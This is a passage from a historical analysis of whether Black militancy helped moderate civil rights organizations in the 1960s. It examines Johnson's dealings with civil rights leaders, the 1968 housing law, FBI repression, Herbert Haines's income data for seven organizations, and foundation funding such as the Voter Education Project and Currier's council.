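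The treatment of Farmer is harder to explain if Johnson was trying to strengthen moderates against militants. In the summer of 1965 CORE's convention voted to demand withdrawal from Vietnam, and Farmer persuaded it to reverse the vote by two to one. Nobody from the White House contacted him. He was planning to leave CORE to run a national literacy program, and the federal antipoverty agency was ready to provide $890,000 for it. After the plan leaked on Christmas Day, the head of the agency stopped returning his calls. King asked Adam Clayton Powell, the chairman of the House committee responsible, what had happened. By Farmer's account, Powell replied that he liked the proposal but the president had asked him to "axe it".

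That story passed from Powell to King to Farmer before anyone recorded it. Meanwhile, Johnson was telling Randolph that he supported the program "a thousand percent", but the money did not come. Farmer left CORE anyway, and the organization moved toward Black Power under his successor, Floyd McKissick.

### The 1966 bill and the break with King

In 1966 Johnson asked Congress to ban racial discrimination in the sale and rental of housing. The House passed a weakened version in August. In September supporters twice tried to end a Senate filibuster, but the votes of 54 to 42 and 52 to 41 fell well short of the required two thirds. The bill died without a final vote, as Germany, Matthews and Selverstone note in *Lyndon B. Johnson and Clarence M. Mitchell Jr. on 15 February 1967*.

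White opposition to fair housing, which helped defeat the 1966 civil rights bill, was older than Black Power. Stokely Carmichael of SNCC made that slogan famous in June 1966. There were riots in Chicago and Cleveland in July, and in August white crowds threw rocks at King's open-housing marchers in Chicago. But California voters had already repealed their state's fair housing law by a large margin in November 1964, in the same election in which they gave Johnson a comfortable majority. Dirksen had supplied Republican votes for the laws of 1964 and 1965, but he opposed the 1966 bill's housing section. The earlier laws had mostly changed life in the South, while a national housing law would affect white neighborhoods in his own state.

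Johnson and King had been growing apart since the spring of 1965, when King called for a negotiated peace in Vietnam. On April 4, 1967, at Riverside Church in New York, King condemned the war outright and called his own government the world's greatest purveyor of violence. The NAACP's board responded that merging the civil rights and peace movements would be a serious tactical mistake. Wilkins remained welcome at the White House. He had spent part of 1965 touring Europe for the State Department, telling audiences about American progress on race.

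If officials had judged leaders by how well they could compete with Black Power, King should have become more valuable to them in 1967, because he still preached nonviolence and integration and had a following among young people that Wilkins lacked. Johnson seems to have judged him mainly by whether he supported the Vietnam War. A president can prefer one moderate to another for reasons unrelated to militants, and this preference left Johnson with the leaders who had the least influence where people were rioting.

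### The Kerner Commission and the 1968 act

The Detroit riot of July 1967 killed 43 people. Johnson sent in federal troops and appointed a commission on the riots under Otto Kerner, the governor of Illinois, with Wilkins as one of its members. At the end of February 1968, the commission reported that no organization had planned or directed the riots, which undercut the theory of outside agitators that Johnson and many members of Congress had favored. It blamed much of the rioting on white racism and asked for two million new jobs and six million new homes.

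Riots had alarmed the government, and it had asked a group of moderates what to do. Up to this point, events were close to what the radical flank effect would predict. But Johnson canceled the ceremony at which he was to receive the group's report, and refused to sign letters thanking the commissioners. He thought they had ignored what he had already done, and he did not know where he would find the money. Congress did not enact the program the report recommended.

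Congress did pass a housing law in 1968. The House had approved a bill to protect civil rights workers in August 1967, and in early 1968 senators added a ban on housing discrimination. Three attempts to end the filibuster failed, Dirksen changed sides, and a fourth attempt succeeded on March 4 by 65 to 32. The Senate passed the bill a week later. King was murdered on April 4, so his death and the riots that followed cannot explain the Senate's decision, but they may well explain why the House accepted the Senate's version on April 10, with soldiers on the streets of Washington.

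The riots of 1967 could also have influenced the Senate. Dirksen opposed a ban on housing discrimination in 1966 but accepted one after the worst summer of riots yet, and he gave the danger of further violence as one of his reasons. Few other episodes in the period come as close to meeting the test for a concession won by fear. His explanation was public, however, so it has the same weakness as Kennedy's warnings to white Southerners. He was also speaking of riots rather than militant groups, and the established organizations had been lobbying for the same measure since 1966.

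To get the law passed, its supporters had to accept a section on riots that senators attached. It made traveling between states or using interstate communications with the intent of inciting a riot a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Many of the senators had in mind Carmichael and H. Rap Brown, his successor at SNCC. A year later the government used the section to charge eight people, including Bobby Seale of the Black Panthers, over protests at the 1968 Democratic convention. The housing section was weaker, because the housing department could investigate complaints and try to settle them but could not order a landlord to do anything.

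### Concessions and repression together

The anti-riot section was the public part of a larger effort against militants, most of which the FBI carried out in secret.

| Date | Gains | Repression |
|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | Two convention seats and a new rule for 1968 | FBI taps the Freedom Democrats' headquarters and King's hotel room |
| November–December 1964 | Johnson orders a voting rights bill | FBI mails King a threatening letter and a tape from its surveillance |
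| August 1967 | Senate confirms Thurgood Marshall, formerly the NAACP's chief lawyer, as the first Black Supreme Court justice | FBI begins a secret program to disrupt Black nationalist groups |
| March 4, 1968 | Senate ends the filibuster against the housing bill | FBI expands the program to more cities |
| April 1968 | Fair housing becomes law | The same law punishes incitement to riot |

The FBI targeted King as well as militants, which does not fit a simple version of the radical flank theory, in which the government rewards moderates and punishes militants. In November 1964, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover publicly called King the "most notorious liar" in the country. Days later an agent mailed the package to King's office, with a letter telling him there was only "one way out" before his exposure. King had just won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Johnson would soon discuss the voting rights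 bill with him.

Johnson had a part in some of this. He had invited the FBI squad to Atlantic City. He knew about the surveillance of King, and in July 1964 he said that he did not want to be in touch with King, adding, "You know his record." But he also asked one of Hoover's assistants to stop the director from picking a fight with King. Marshall remembered that Johnson was shocked when he and Katzenbach told him that the FBI was offering recordings of King to reporters. Katzenbach believed that Johnson then stopped this, at least for a time. A congressional investigation did not connect Johnson to the package.

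Officials also favored some moderates over others. At the end of 1964 Katzenbach advised Johnson to stay away from a banquet in King's honor because going might "elevate King" over Wilkins. Growing militancy did not make the FBI any friendlier to King, and his moderate reputation gave him little protection. When the FBI began its program against what it called "black nationalist, hate-type organizations" in August 1967, it named King's SCLC as a target alongside SNCC, CORE and the Nation of Islam. The next March it told its offices to prevent the rise of a Black "messiah", and considered King a candidate if he ever abandoned nonviolence.

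### Why greater militancy brought less

White backlash is the most familiar explanation for the poorer results after 1965. It cannot have started with Black Power, because Wallace won about 30 percent of the vote in Democratic primaries in Wisconsin and Indiana in the spring of 1964, before the Harlem riot. But it had much more effect later. Republicans gained 47 House seats in November 1966, and many northern Democrats became nervous about anything that looked like a reward for rioters. Backlash helps explain why Johnson could not get his programs through Congress, but it does not by itself explain why a more conservative Congress passed the ban on housing discrimination that a more liberal one had rejected.

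The change in the movement's demands probably explains more. Desegregating a lunch counter or registering a voter cost the Treasury very little, and the results could come quickly. Black registration in Mississippi rose from 6.7 percent in 1964 to 59.4 percent in 1968. Jobs and housing required more money and time. The nonwhite unemployment rate was 64 percent higher than the white rate in 1947 and 124 percent higher by 1962, a gap no court order could close. The established organizations were not ready for the new demands. Wilkins admitted that nobody, including the NAACP, had a workable program for the northern ghettos, and his labor secretary, Herbert Hill, dismissed the government's war on poverty as a "BB shot".

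The war in Vietnam made these expensive demands harder to meet. In January 1965 Johnson had told King that his main education and poverty bills would each cost about $1.5 billion. By 1967 the war was costing around $20 billion a year. In June 1968 Congress finally agreed to raise taxes to help pay for the war, but it insisted on cutting $6 billion from other spending. The war cannot explain the defeat of the ban on housing discrimination in 1966, though, because the ban would have cost almost nothing.

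The line between moderates and militants also became harder to draw, which bears most directly on the claim that a radical flank helps moderates. The contrast helps moderates only while officials see them as a separate group with something to offer, as they saw Wilkins and King in 1963 and 1964. By 1967 King was attacking the war, and FBI files listed him with the Nation of Islam. Wilkins was plainly separate from the militants, but he had little left to bargain with, because Johnson could count on him and on nearly all Black voters without giving them anything more. In June 1965 his colleague Gloster Current had warned him against being pleased that more than 95 percent of Black voters were with the Democrats.

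## The income of seven civil rights organizations, 1952 to 1970

Tapes and memoranda record what officials said on particular days. Herbert Haines looked at the income of the moderates' organizations to judge whether a whole decade of growing militancy helped or hurt them. People who turn against an organization usually stop giving it money, and the lost income appears in its accounts even if nobody explains why.

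Haines wanted to test the backlash theory, which holds that militants turned white supporters against the movement as a whole. If the theory were right, gifts to the NAACP and the Urban League should have fallen as riots and Black Power spread, but Haines expected them to rise.

### How Haines measured support

Haines collected figures for 1952 to 1970 on the exogenous income (money from outside sources) of the seven organizations he had ranked, from the Urban League to SNCC. This income included government funds and gifts from social clubs and fraternal orders, but not members' dues. The measure would therefore not reflect the NAACP's loss of nearly 80,000 members in 1964 unless outside donors also stopped giving.

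Haines took a rise in the moderates' outside income as a sign that radicals had helped them, and a fall as a sign that radicals had harmed them. White Americans had once considered the NAACP radical, but Haines argued that they became more willing to support it when more radical groups appeared. Morgan regards this argument as the central point of Haines's thesis.

The figures can show whether the moderates' income rose while radical groups were growing, but not why donors gave. Someone who wrote a check to the Urban League in the autumn of 1967 might have been frightened by the Detroit riot, or might simply have wanted to pay for job training. The argument therefore depends on ruling out other reasons for the increase.

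### The Urban League's share of the increase

According to Morgan's review of Haines's book, Haines found that the moderate groups' outside income generally increased from 1957 and that the whole movement's income rose dramatically during the 1960s. The income of SNCC and CORE generally fell after 1965. The book has detailed income tables in an appendix, but the review gives only the direction of change.

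*Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin, summarizes Haines's article and then graphs the income of the same seven organizations over the same years. The scales of the graphs give a rough idea of the amounts. They run up to $16 million when the Urban League is included and only $3.5 million when it is left out. None of the other six organizations can therefore have received more than $3.5 million in any one year, and the Urban League probably received $10 million or more in its best year.

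Much of the money the moderates gained went to the Urban League. This complicates Haines's reading, because the League was an unusual civil rights organization. Dobson (2014), in *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement*, a history of the foundations that backed the movement, says the League did not engage in civil rights advocacy at all. That is an exaggeration, since Whitney Young bargained with two presidents and helped lead the March on Washington. But the League mainly worked on jobs and social services, which companies and government departments could fund without caring who was moderate and who was radical.

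In his 1984 article, Haines noted that corporations, foundations and the federal government had become more important as donors. He took this as a sign that part of the business elite wanted to calm Black urban neighborhoods and was ready to meet demands it considered manageable. If he was right, those donors were reacting largely to riots, and their giving would be only weak evidence that militant groups helped the moderates.

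### Other reasons for the increase

Several explanations could account for rising income, and they make different predictions about who should have gained and when.

| Explanation | Moderates' income | SNCC's and CORE's income | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlash against the whole movement | Falls | Falls | As riots and Black Power spread, after 1965 |
| Donors prefer moderates because of radicals | Rises | Falls, or rises less | As militancy grows |
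| Publicity from nonviolent campaigns | Rises | Rises | Around the big campaigns of 1960 to 1965 |
| More giving to charity in general | Rises | Rises | Steadily throughout |
| What Haines found | General rise from 1957 | General fall after 1965 | Dramatic rise in the movement's total during the 1960s |

The backlash theory fits the income data poorly. White voters may well have turned against civil rights after 1965, but the moderate organizations' outside supporters did not abandon them. This is the study's most secure result because it depends only on whether the moderates' income rose or fell, not on any assumption about donors' motives.

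The other explanations are harder to tell apart. The decline that Morgan reports for SNCC and CORE came only after 1965. Until then, the movement's total income was growing quickly, as one would expect from publicity about the sit-ins and marches. After 1965, the incomes of radicals and moderates moved in opposite directions, so those years best fit Haines's explanation, the radical flank effect. But Congress had already passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act by then, and the moderates were getting least from Washington in those years.

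The increase also started early. In 1957 SNCC did not exist, and few white Americans had heard of the Nation of Islam. Dobson describes the movement as languishing between the last of the bus boycotts that year and the student sit-ins of early 1960. Some of the new money was connected to deaths in wealthy families. After Marshall Field III, a Chicago newspaper publisher, died in 1956, his widow Ruth led the Field Foundation to put much more into civil rights. Edgar Stern of New Orleans basically supported segregation, and his family's fund paid for no civil rights work until he died in 1959 and his widow Edith and their children changed its direction. The Montgomery bus boycott was arguably radical by the standards of 1957, which would make King the radical who helped the NAACP. That is a reasonable reading of Haines, but it is very different from the popular story about Malcolm X.

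Inflation explains only part of the growth, since consumer prices rose by nearly 40 percent between 1957 and 1970. Americans were also getting richer, so charities of many kinds could expect larger gifts. Comparing the seven organizations with charities that had no radical flank, such as hospitals or colleges, would help show how much of the remaining growth came from militancy. A large change of policy at one foundation could also affect the total. The Ford Foundation gave little or nothing to civil rights advocacy before the mid-1960s, then began funding it on a massive scale. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Ford's grants in the late 1960s favored established organizations working in education and law. That pattern fits a preference for moderates, although a preference for education and law would have favored the same kind of organization anyway.

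Dobson quotes Jack Greenberg, who then ran the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, on why donors gave in 1963. Greenberg remembered a fund-raising breakfast at the Carlyle, an expensive New York hotel, after the murder of Medgar Evers in Mississippi and the bombings in Birmingham. The guests were wealthy people and representatives of companies and foundations, many of whom Greenberg had never seen before. He thought they had until then been "largely oblivious" to the problems of Black people. By his account, white violence prompted the breakfast, and the speakers explained to the guests what Black people were living through.

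Elsewhere Dobson writes that Malcolm X "almost certainly" helped the movement by making it look reasonable to white Americans, but he does not mention Malcolm X in his account of how these donors came to give. Greenberg is only one witness, and fund-raisers do not always know why people give. A guest at the Carlyle breakfast could have worried about the Nation of Islam without saying so. Still, the one firsthand account of a sudden increase in giving points to sympathy with the victims of white violence.

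A 1986 study by the sociologists J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert supports Haines's view that disruption attracted money. According to *Organizational Issues*, they combined newspaper reports of movement events with funding data and found that mobilization came before outside funding. Donors concentrated more on moderate organizations later in the 1960s, and funding fell after 1973, once disruption had declined. These findings do not establish whether sit-ins or riots attracted the money in the early 1960s. Jenkins and Eckert also found that some grants went to militant organizations, apparently because donors wanted to support them, so not all of the money was a reward for moderation.

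The Legal Defense Fund may have gained from protest in a more practical way. Thousands of demonstrators went to jail and needed lawyers to get them out, which gave donors an obvious reason to contribute. Tax law helped too. Dobson writes that the fund was the only one of the most important groups with charitable status, and many foundations were unsure whether they could legally give to groups without it. A foundation that gave to the fund but not to SNCC might have been following legal advice. Foundation grants could make a great difference. Greenberg recalled that in the 1950s the fund had considered $100 a big contribution, and in 1961 a single foundation pledged it $75,000 over three years.

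SNCC and CORE also lost donors for reasons that had little to do with the moderates. SNCC came out against the Vietnam War in January 1966. In the summer of 1967 its newsletter published an attack on Israel, and SNCC lost many Jewish supporters as a result. Some of its members had not wanted the money anyway. John Lewis, who led SNCC from 1963 to 1966, wrote that there was always "a current of distrust about money" in the organization, and that it would choose independence over money if it had to.

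If donors who left SNCC and CORE gave to the Urban League, the radicals did help the moderates financially, whatever the quarrel was about. But this could explain only part of the League's gain, because neither SNCC nor CORE ever received more than $3.5 million in a year, and both probably received far less. Their former donors could not have supplied most of the League's income at its height. The rest must have come from new donors or from existing donors giving more, and the theory needs to explain why they gave.

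### A worked example from 1963

An organization's income can rise while its share of all the money stays the same, but a preference for moderates should change the shares. The money pledged at the Carlyle, for example, went into a common pool, so it could raise an organization's income without indicating such a preference.

Stephen Currier, a philanthropist who ran the Taconic Foundation with his wife Audrey, organized the breakfast, hoping to raise $1.5 million. The money passed through the Council for United Civil Rights Leadership, which Malcolm X later denounced in Detroit. Currier let the organizations decide how to divide the money. According to Lewis, Wilkins did most of the work on a formula that based each group's share on its existing budget. SNCC received $15,000, and Lewis remembered every other group getting at least $100,000.

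The New York Times put the total at $565,000 in July 1963. SNCC's share was therefore 15,000 ÷ 565,000, or 2.7 percent, and a group that received $100,000 got 17.7 percent. (Lewis remembered a total of $800,000, which would make the shares 1.9 and 12.5 percent. With the smaller total, no more than five other groups could have received $100,000 each, so his memory of either the total or the grants may be a little generous.)

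The Council seems to have raised about another $1 million over the next two years, for a total of around $1.6 million. Suppose that it divided all of this by the same formula:

| | First $565,000 | Share | Whole $1.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNCC | $15,000 | 2.7 percent | About $42,000 |
| A group receiving Lewis's minimum | $100,000 | 17.7 percent | About $283,000 |

The gap between the two grows from $85,000 to about $241,000, even though no donor in this example has chosen between them. The organizations themselves wrote the formula, which keeps the shares fixed, and SNCC's share was small because its budget was small. Someone who looked only at the dollar amounts would see most of the money going to the larger organizations and hardly any to SNCC, and might wrongly conclude that donors had come to prefer moderates.

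CORE and SCLC also received money from the pool, though Haines placed both on the radical side of his ranking. According to Lewis, each received at least $100,000, so an organization known for direct action could still get a large grant in 1963.

The Council's later history is harder to reconcile with Haines's theory. Its funding began to dwindle after the Voting Rights Act passed in 1965, and it disbanded in 1966, the year of Black Power. If growing militancy made people eager to fund moderates, a fund managed largely by moderates should have done well that year. The theory could still hold, because the Council also supported SNCC and CORE, and donors who wanted nothing to do with Black Power could give directly to the Urban League instead. But donors may equally have thought that the two new laws had achieved the movement's goals.

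### Missing figures and missing groups

Morgan's most serious complaint is that 46 percent of the exogenous income is "either estimated or missing". Haines admitted that these gaps made his argument imperfect and explained them in three pages of footnotes. SCLC and CORE had refused to show him their complete financial records.

His partial answer was that the figures were thorough for the moderate organizations, such as the NAACP, whose income he was trying to explain. His data were also more extensive than those earlier scholars of the movement had used. This answer works well against the backlash theory, which is a claim about the moderates. Only a very large error could make a fall in income look like a dramatic rise. If an organization's income had not changed but the figures showed it tripling, the later figure would have to be three times the true amount.

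The gaps are a bigger problem for comparisons between moderates and radicals. Suppose the moderates and the radicals each received $2 million in some year. If $1 million of the radicals' income is missing from the records, the moderates appear to have received two thirds of the total. A growing gap in CORE's accounts would therefore look like a growing preference for the Urban League. The decline in SNCC's and CORE's income after 1965 is probably real, since both were losing white supporters at the time, but its exact size is among the least certain parts of the study.

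Morgan also criticized the omission of the Nation of Islam and the Black Panthers. This does not affect the figures for the moderates' income, but it means that the income data do not measure the growth of those two groups. Haines could compare the moderates' income with the dates of riots, speeches and new slogans, but the results depend on the choice of events. The 1963 increase came after Birmingham and the murder of Evers, and during a period of heavy news coverage of Malcolm X. The effects of these events cannot be separated with only one figure a year for each organization.

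A single ranking also does not suit the whole period, because the groups changed. A donor who stopped giving to SNCC in 1967 was leaving a very different organization from the one that had shared in Currier's fund.

### From donations to federal concessions

Private donations could help the moderates win federal concessions indirectly, by paying for lobbyists and lawyers. In the crucial year of 1963, though, the NAACP already had experienced lobbyists, who had until then lacked a president's support.

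Federal grants could themselves be concessions. An increase in federal money for the Urban League after the riots would be good evidence of one, but it could also result from earlier laws. The Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, the main law of Johnson's war on poverty, set up programs that paid outside organizations to provide services. The League was well placed to do such work, so a grant made under the act in 1967 might have nothing to do with Black Power.

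Officials also tried to direct private money. In June 1961 Robert Kennedy and his staff urged several foundations and the main civil rights groups to focus on registering Black voters instead of protesting. The foundations paid for the resulting program, which supplied a quarter of SNCC's budget in 1962. In Haines's figures this money would count as outside support for the most radical of the seven organizations. But Kennedy had encouraged the donors because he wanted less protest, so a rise in a radical group's income did not always mean that its donors approved of its tactics.

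In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines also cited legislation to argue that growing Black radicalism had advanced many of the moderates' goals. He noted that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act, the Economic Opportunity Act, the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 and the Voting Rights Act during what he called "an unprecedented racial crisis", when many Black people seemed to have given up on gradual and legal methods. Because these laws met the moderates' long-standing demands, he inferred that officials had preferred those demands to radical ones.

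The argument's one great strength is that it explains the timing better than decades of lobbying do. Something changed between 1962 and 1964, and the crisis in the streets is an obvious possible cause.

In 1964 the practical alternative to the moderates' bill was a weaker bill or none at all, which southern senators were demanding. No one in Congress was proposing a bill for the separation that the Nation of Islam wanted, and SNCC agreed with Wilkins on much of the substance. Officials therefore had no real choice between radical and moderate demands, and the fact that the laws matched the NAACP's requests does not show that officials were trying to avoid something more radical.

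Two of the four laws, the antipoverty and education acts, were central parts of Johnson's own program. Riots and protest may have strengthened his case for spending money on poor neighborhoods, but he had reasons to want both laws even without a threat from militants. Much of the money also went to white people.

The larger difficulty is that Haines ranks King's SCLC among the radicals. Its campaigns in Birmingham and Selma therefore count as radical pressure, and a law that followed them counts as a gain for the moderates Wilkins and Young. That may be a fair description of 1963 and 1965, but it differs from the claim about Malcolm X, in which King is the moderate who benefits.

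## Foundation money and the conditions attached to it

Minutes, memos and reports about particular grants sometimes show why donors gave, which annual income totals cannot, because donors had to say what the money was for and recipients argued about what they might lose by accepting it. The best-documented grants are those that several foundations made for voter registration from 1962. Records are less complete for the common fund that Stephen Currier started in 1963 and for the Ford Foundation's grants later in the decade.

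### Robert Kennedy's offer to the Freedom Riders

On June 16, 1961, a month after white mobs attacked the Freedom Riders in Alabama, Robert Kennedy met some of the young activists at the Justice Department and urged them to give up direct action and register voters instead. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Freedom Ride Leader Diane Nash Rebuffs AG Robert Kennedy*, he hinted that foundation grants might follow if they did. Diane Nash, who had helped lead the Nashville sit-ins, refused, and most of the group agreed with her.

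Kennedy told the movement that the vote would attack the cause of segregation, and that the government had stronger legal powers over voting than over lunch counters. Dobson adds two reasons that Kennedy kept to himself. He expected registration to provoke less white violence than demonstrations, and he assumed that most new Black voters would be Democrats. New Georgia Encyclopedia's *Voter Education Project* reports that he also asked several leading groups to pause their protests briefly. The NAACP agreed, but SCLC, SNCC and CORE did not.

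The foundations' motives are harder to establish, because some of them wanted to support civil rights before Kennedy asked. According to Chin's *Dealing with Funders*, Currier and his wife set up the Taconic Foundation in the late 1950s, and it was soon funding most of the large national organizations. The idea of a registration drive was not new either. Faulkenbury (2019), in *Poll Power Money Power*, traces it to King's 1958 Crusade for Citizenship, which was meant to cover a dozen southern cities but never raised enough money.

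From July 1961 to March 1962, about two dozen donors, officials and civil rights leaders met privately to plan what became the Voter Education Project. One of them was Leslie Dunbar, the director of the Southern Regional Council. Dunbar's *Memo to members of the Executive Committee* (1961), written on July 31, lists Currier and two colleagues from Taconic, people from the Field and New World foundations, Burke Marshall of the Justice Department, and Marion Barry and Charles McDew of SNCC. The list supports Faulkenbury's account of a joint effort, but it cannot show who was leading whom.

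The project's own staff were unsure of its origin. Facing South's *Planting Seeds* (1984) describes a history they compiled in 1979, in which they offered four theories. One was that wealthy donors had acted out of either foresight or disapproval of direct action such as the Freedom Rides. Another was that the Kennedy administration wanted the movement's energy to produce more political results.

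An early planning document fits the view that the founders hoped to avoid trouble. The catalog entry for the Southern Regional Council's *Memo for discussion regarding Voter Education Project* (1961) lists sixteen southern cities, from Alexandria, Virginia, to Houston. None is in Alabama or Mississippi, where violence was most likely. (They may simply have been the places where the Southern Regional Council had contacts.)

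### The tax ruling and the rules

Foundations that engaged in political activity could lose their tax exemption, and the law was vague about what counted as political. SNCC, CORE and SCLC also lacked charitable status. The planners arranged for the Southern Regional Council, which had that status, to receive the grants and pay the other groups as contractors. Robert Kennedy obtained what Dobson calls a "special dispensation" for this arrangement from Mortimer Caplin, the head of the Internal Revenue Service.

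Dobson says the arrangement was not furtive. Faulkenbury says that officials worked it out quietly and that the project kept its donors' names out of press releases so that southern conservatives would not learn who was paying. Both could be right, since the parties could acknowledge the ruling publicly without naming the donors.

The ruling was a federal concession, and its timing fits the radical flank claim unusually well. The Freedom Riders alarmed officials in May 1961, and in June officials began arranging something of value for the movement. But CORE and SNCC, the militant groups that had caused the alarm, could collect money alongside the NAACP and the Urban League. Kennedy was trying to change what the militants did, which is different from rewarding moderates for being less threatening.

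The project opened on April 1, 1962. SNCC Digital Gateway's *Voter Education Project launches* reports a first grant of $870,000 from the Stern Family Fund, Taconic and Field. Dunbar later estimated the project's income at about $325,000 a year through 1964, or $975,000 in all. The money went to all five big national groups and, at Dunbar's insistence, to some local ones.

Foundation money came with a good deal of paperwork. Instructions from the Voter Education Project (1962) required recipients to send in weekly reports with receipts, certified and signed by the person in charge. Recipients could not use the money to pay anyone's poll tax, a fee that some southern states charged voters, even as a loan. When SCLC's administration proved too disorganized, the project suspended payments to the group until its administration improved.

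The pressure to show results mattered more than the requirement to submit receipts. The Voter Education Project's *Results of VEP Programs* (1964) reported 327,588 new registrations by the end of 1963. Texas accounted for 120,590 of them, including exactly 100,000 in the project's second period, a figure that must be an estimate. Mississippi accounted for 3,228, or 1 percent. The project stopped paying for work in Mississippi around that time because so few people had managed to register. Judging grants by numbers moved money away from the state where SNCC was taking the greatest risks, whether or not any donor objected to SNCC's tactics.

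### How SNCC and CORE used the money

SNCC's members argued about the offer all summer. According to one secondhand account, they heard at their July meeting in Baltimore that people who did voter registration work could expect money and even exemption from the military draft. One participant complained that someone was buying the student movement.

The minutes (SNCC, 1961) describe a less definite offer. Charles Jones, who had discussed a registration program with the singer Harry Belafonte, told the meeting that the money was still only an assumption and did not depend on SNCC accepting the program. He recommended giving registration top priority without excluding sit-ins. Jones favored registration, so he had a reason to play down any conditions, but the decisions made at the meeting do not suggest that SNCC was about to give up protest. SNCC told its field secretary to work on the Freedom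 Rides as well as in a rural Georgia county, and it postponed a meeting with Burke Marshall because it had not yet settled its own role. It also decided to ask Taconic, Field and other funders to help pay for a fall conference, expected to cost $4,575.

The argument nearly broke up the organization in August, at a meeting at the Highlander Folk School in Tennessee. As SNCC Digital Gateway's *SNCC debates direct action & voter registration at Highlander* recounts, Nash's allies thought the administration was trying to make the movement less militant. Their opponents pointed out that local Black leaders wanted help with registration. Ella Baker, an older organizer whom both sides trusted, proposed two wings, one for direct action led by Nash and one for registration led by Jones.

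The distinction between voter registration and direct action did not hold in Mississippi. Reggie Robinson, a SNCC worker, said that anyone who talked about voter registration there would get hit on the head, and "that's as direct as you can get." SNCC had also become interested in registration before the foundations' money arrived. According to the July minutes, Bob Moses, a volunteer, suggested a Mississippi project, and he was working in McComb that summer, months before the Voter Education Project opened.

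Some of the grants then paid for the kind of confrontation that Kennedy had hoped to avoid. *VEP 3-1, Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (Dallas County, Ala.)* (1963), a file in the project's archives, contains field reports from Selma in February and March 1963. White resistance to registration there later drew King to the city, and the marches of 1965 followed. CORE told the project from Louisiana that local activists were moving beyond a "VEP outlook" and beginning to see the need for direct nonviolent tactics against the registrar. CORE put this in a report to its funder, so it presumably did not expect to lose its grant for it.

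In Mississippi, the project even helped militants get around a moderate organization. The NAACP's national leaders opposed a registration drive in the state. At the project's urging, local NAACP members joined with SNCC and CORE in 1962 to form the Council of Federated Organizations, which could take the money without the national office's consent. The council later helped create the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, which caused trouble for Johnson at Atlantic City.

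Even so, some recipients remained cynical about the donors. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* reports that James Forman of SNCC later called the project a "tax dodge" that let foundations friendly to the Democrats register Democratic voters. He still thought SNCC was right to take the money, because SNCC used the work to expose injustices against Black people in the rural South. Julian Bond, who handled SNCC's publicity, similarly said in an undated *Speech concerning Civil Rights Movement overview* that President Kennedy wanted the movement out of the streets and the headlines, and hoped that new voters would help him in 1964.

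### Currier's council

Currier held his fund-raising breakfast at the Carlyle Hotel on June 19, 1963, the day Kennedy sent Congress the details of his civil rights bill. The breakfast led to the Council for United Civil Rights Leadership. Most accounts of both are based on the memoirs of a few people who were at the breakfast, but newspapers and archival records from 1963 show that these memoirs are wrong in several places.

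The two totals reported for the breakfast, Lewis's $800,000 and the New York Times's $565,000, probably measure different things. In early July the council told the Times that it had raised $800,000 toward its goal of $1.5 million, and two weeks later the Times reported how the council had divided the first $565,000.

| Organization | First allocation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NAACP | $125,000 | 22.1 percent |
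| National Urban League | $125,000 | 22.1 percent |
| NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund | $100,000 | 17.7 percent |
| CORE | $100,000 | 17.7 percent |
| SCLC | $50,000 | 8.8 percent |
| National Council of Negro Women | $50,000 | 8.8 percent |
| SNCC | $15,000 | 2.7 percent |

Lewis was right about SNCC's $15,000 but wrong that every other group received at least $100,000. King's SCLC got $50,000, even though Birmingham had made King the best-known civil rights leader in the country and would have brought most of the new donations to him. The budget-based formula gave the NAACP and the Urban League 44 percent of a fund that owed much of its appeal to King's campaign. The two most moderate groups therefore profited from a more disruptive one. But Wilkins had shaped the formula, so the division is not evidence of what the donors preferred.

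SNCC had a place in the council before the March on Washington, although Forman remembered that the other leaders at first kept it out and that he attended his first meeting after the march. SNCC was already on the list of recipients in July. *Memo to Members of Council for United Civil Rights Leadership* (Branton, 1963), dated August 15, names Forman along with Currier, Wilkins and King. Wiley Branton had directed the Voter Education Project before he took on the council's work. Forman may well have missed the council's early meetings.

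Currier had asked to meet King in February 1963, before the Birmingham campaign, so the first steps toward the council were probably not a response to that spring's disorder. The quarrels over donations after Birmingham gave him a more urgent reason. An essay in a volume on the movement edited by the historian Charles Eagles adds two motives: giving Wilkins and Young a regular chance to influence the leaders of SCLC, CORE and SNCC, and using the allocations to keep SNCC on a "responsible" course.

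The council sometimes restrained its more militant members. In October 1963, after the church bombing in Birmingham, James Baldwin and others proposed a national boycott of Christmas shopping. King's SCLC at first supported it, but King backed down after Wilkins and Young objected through the council. James Farmer of CORE recalled that the council talked him out of a televised debate with Malcolm X because Young thought sharing a platform would only give Malcolm X an audience. In both cases the pressure came from other civil rights leaders. The clearest example of a donor's demand is Forman's claim that Currier privately asked him to stop SNCC from using the National Lawyers Guild, a left-wing lawyers' association. But Lewis said the conditions SNCC had feared did not exist.

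Some of the fund's income came from the movement itself. In October 1963 the council signed an agreement with King over his "I Have a Dream" speech (King, 1963, *Agreement between Martin Luther King, Jr. and Council for United Civil Rights*), and then sold an official recording of the speeches at the march.

The council probably never raised the $1.6 million that writers credit it with. Dobson's source for the last million is an article published in the autumn of 1963, which could not have counted money raised in 1964 and 1965. According to another essay in Eagles's volume, the council had only modest sums to distribute after the 1963 drive. Currier resigned in September 1964, and the members were soon divided over Vietnam. Young argued that Johnson would not support them on civil rights unless they supported him on the war, but King and the leaders of SNCC and CORE disagreed. In February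 1966 the council had only $67,000 to distribute. It formally dissolved in January 1967, the month the Curriers' plane disappeared near Puerto Rico.

### Ford's grants and the 1969 tax law

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the Ford Foundation put 2.5 percent of its grant money into what it called minority rights, mostly for education and economic self-help. It made its large grants for civil rights advocacy after McGeorge Bundy, former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, became its president in 1966. The organizations it supported included the Urban League and the NAACP. Faulkenbury notes in *Poll Power* that it also became a donor to the Voter Education Project.

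A grant in Cleveland does not fit the view that this money rewarded moderation. In 1967 Ford gave $175,000 to the city's chapter of CORE, partly for registering voters and training young people. CORE had by then embraced Black Power, and Cleveland had suffered a serious riot the previous summer. That November the city's voters elected Carl Stokes, the first Black mayor of a major American city.

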